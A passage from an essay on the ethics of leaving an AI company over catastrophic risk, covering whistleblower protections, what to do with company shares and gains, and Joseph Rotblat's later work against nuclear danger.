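An employee bound by confidentiality may still be able to make some reports. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was written to protect certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. American securities rules also bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the regulator. A departing employee should get legal advice about what she may disclose and to whom. She should not publish details that would help a rival build the same dangerous model, because that would add to the risk she left to avoid.

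Selling shares to an indifferent buyer does the company little harm. On the rough estimate given earlier, a sale of $10,000 costs the company about $240 in a year. Selling does remove the seller's conflict of interest, and if she is well known and explains the sale publicly, she may also influence other investors. But a large shareholder who quietly sells her voting shares to someone who cares only about profit may make the company slightly worse.

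Shares that an employee forfeits normally stay with the company, so Coxon gained credibility by giving his up but took no money away from Anthropic. Someone who has already earned her shares can instead sell them when the rules allow and use the proceeds for repair. The money she made by staying after the breach is the hardest to justify keeping. If her shares were worth $1 million when the company broke its word and $1.6 million when she sold them, the extra $600,000 should go to work that reduces the danger, or to people the company has harmed. She may also need to use her other gains for repair if her earlier support was a justified wrong.

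Rotblat had no shares to give away, but he changed how he used his skills. He moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how people would use his work. He also helped found an association of British atomic scientists and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about the good and evil uses of nuclear energy. His work with the association led to the Pugwash Conferences, where he met former Manhattan Project colleagues who now shared his concern. In 1985 he wrote that he still could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose. He and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.
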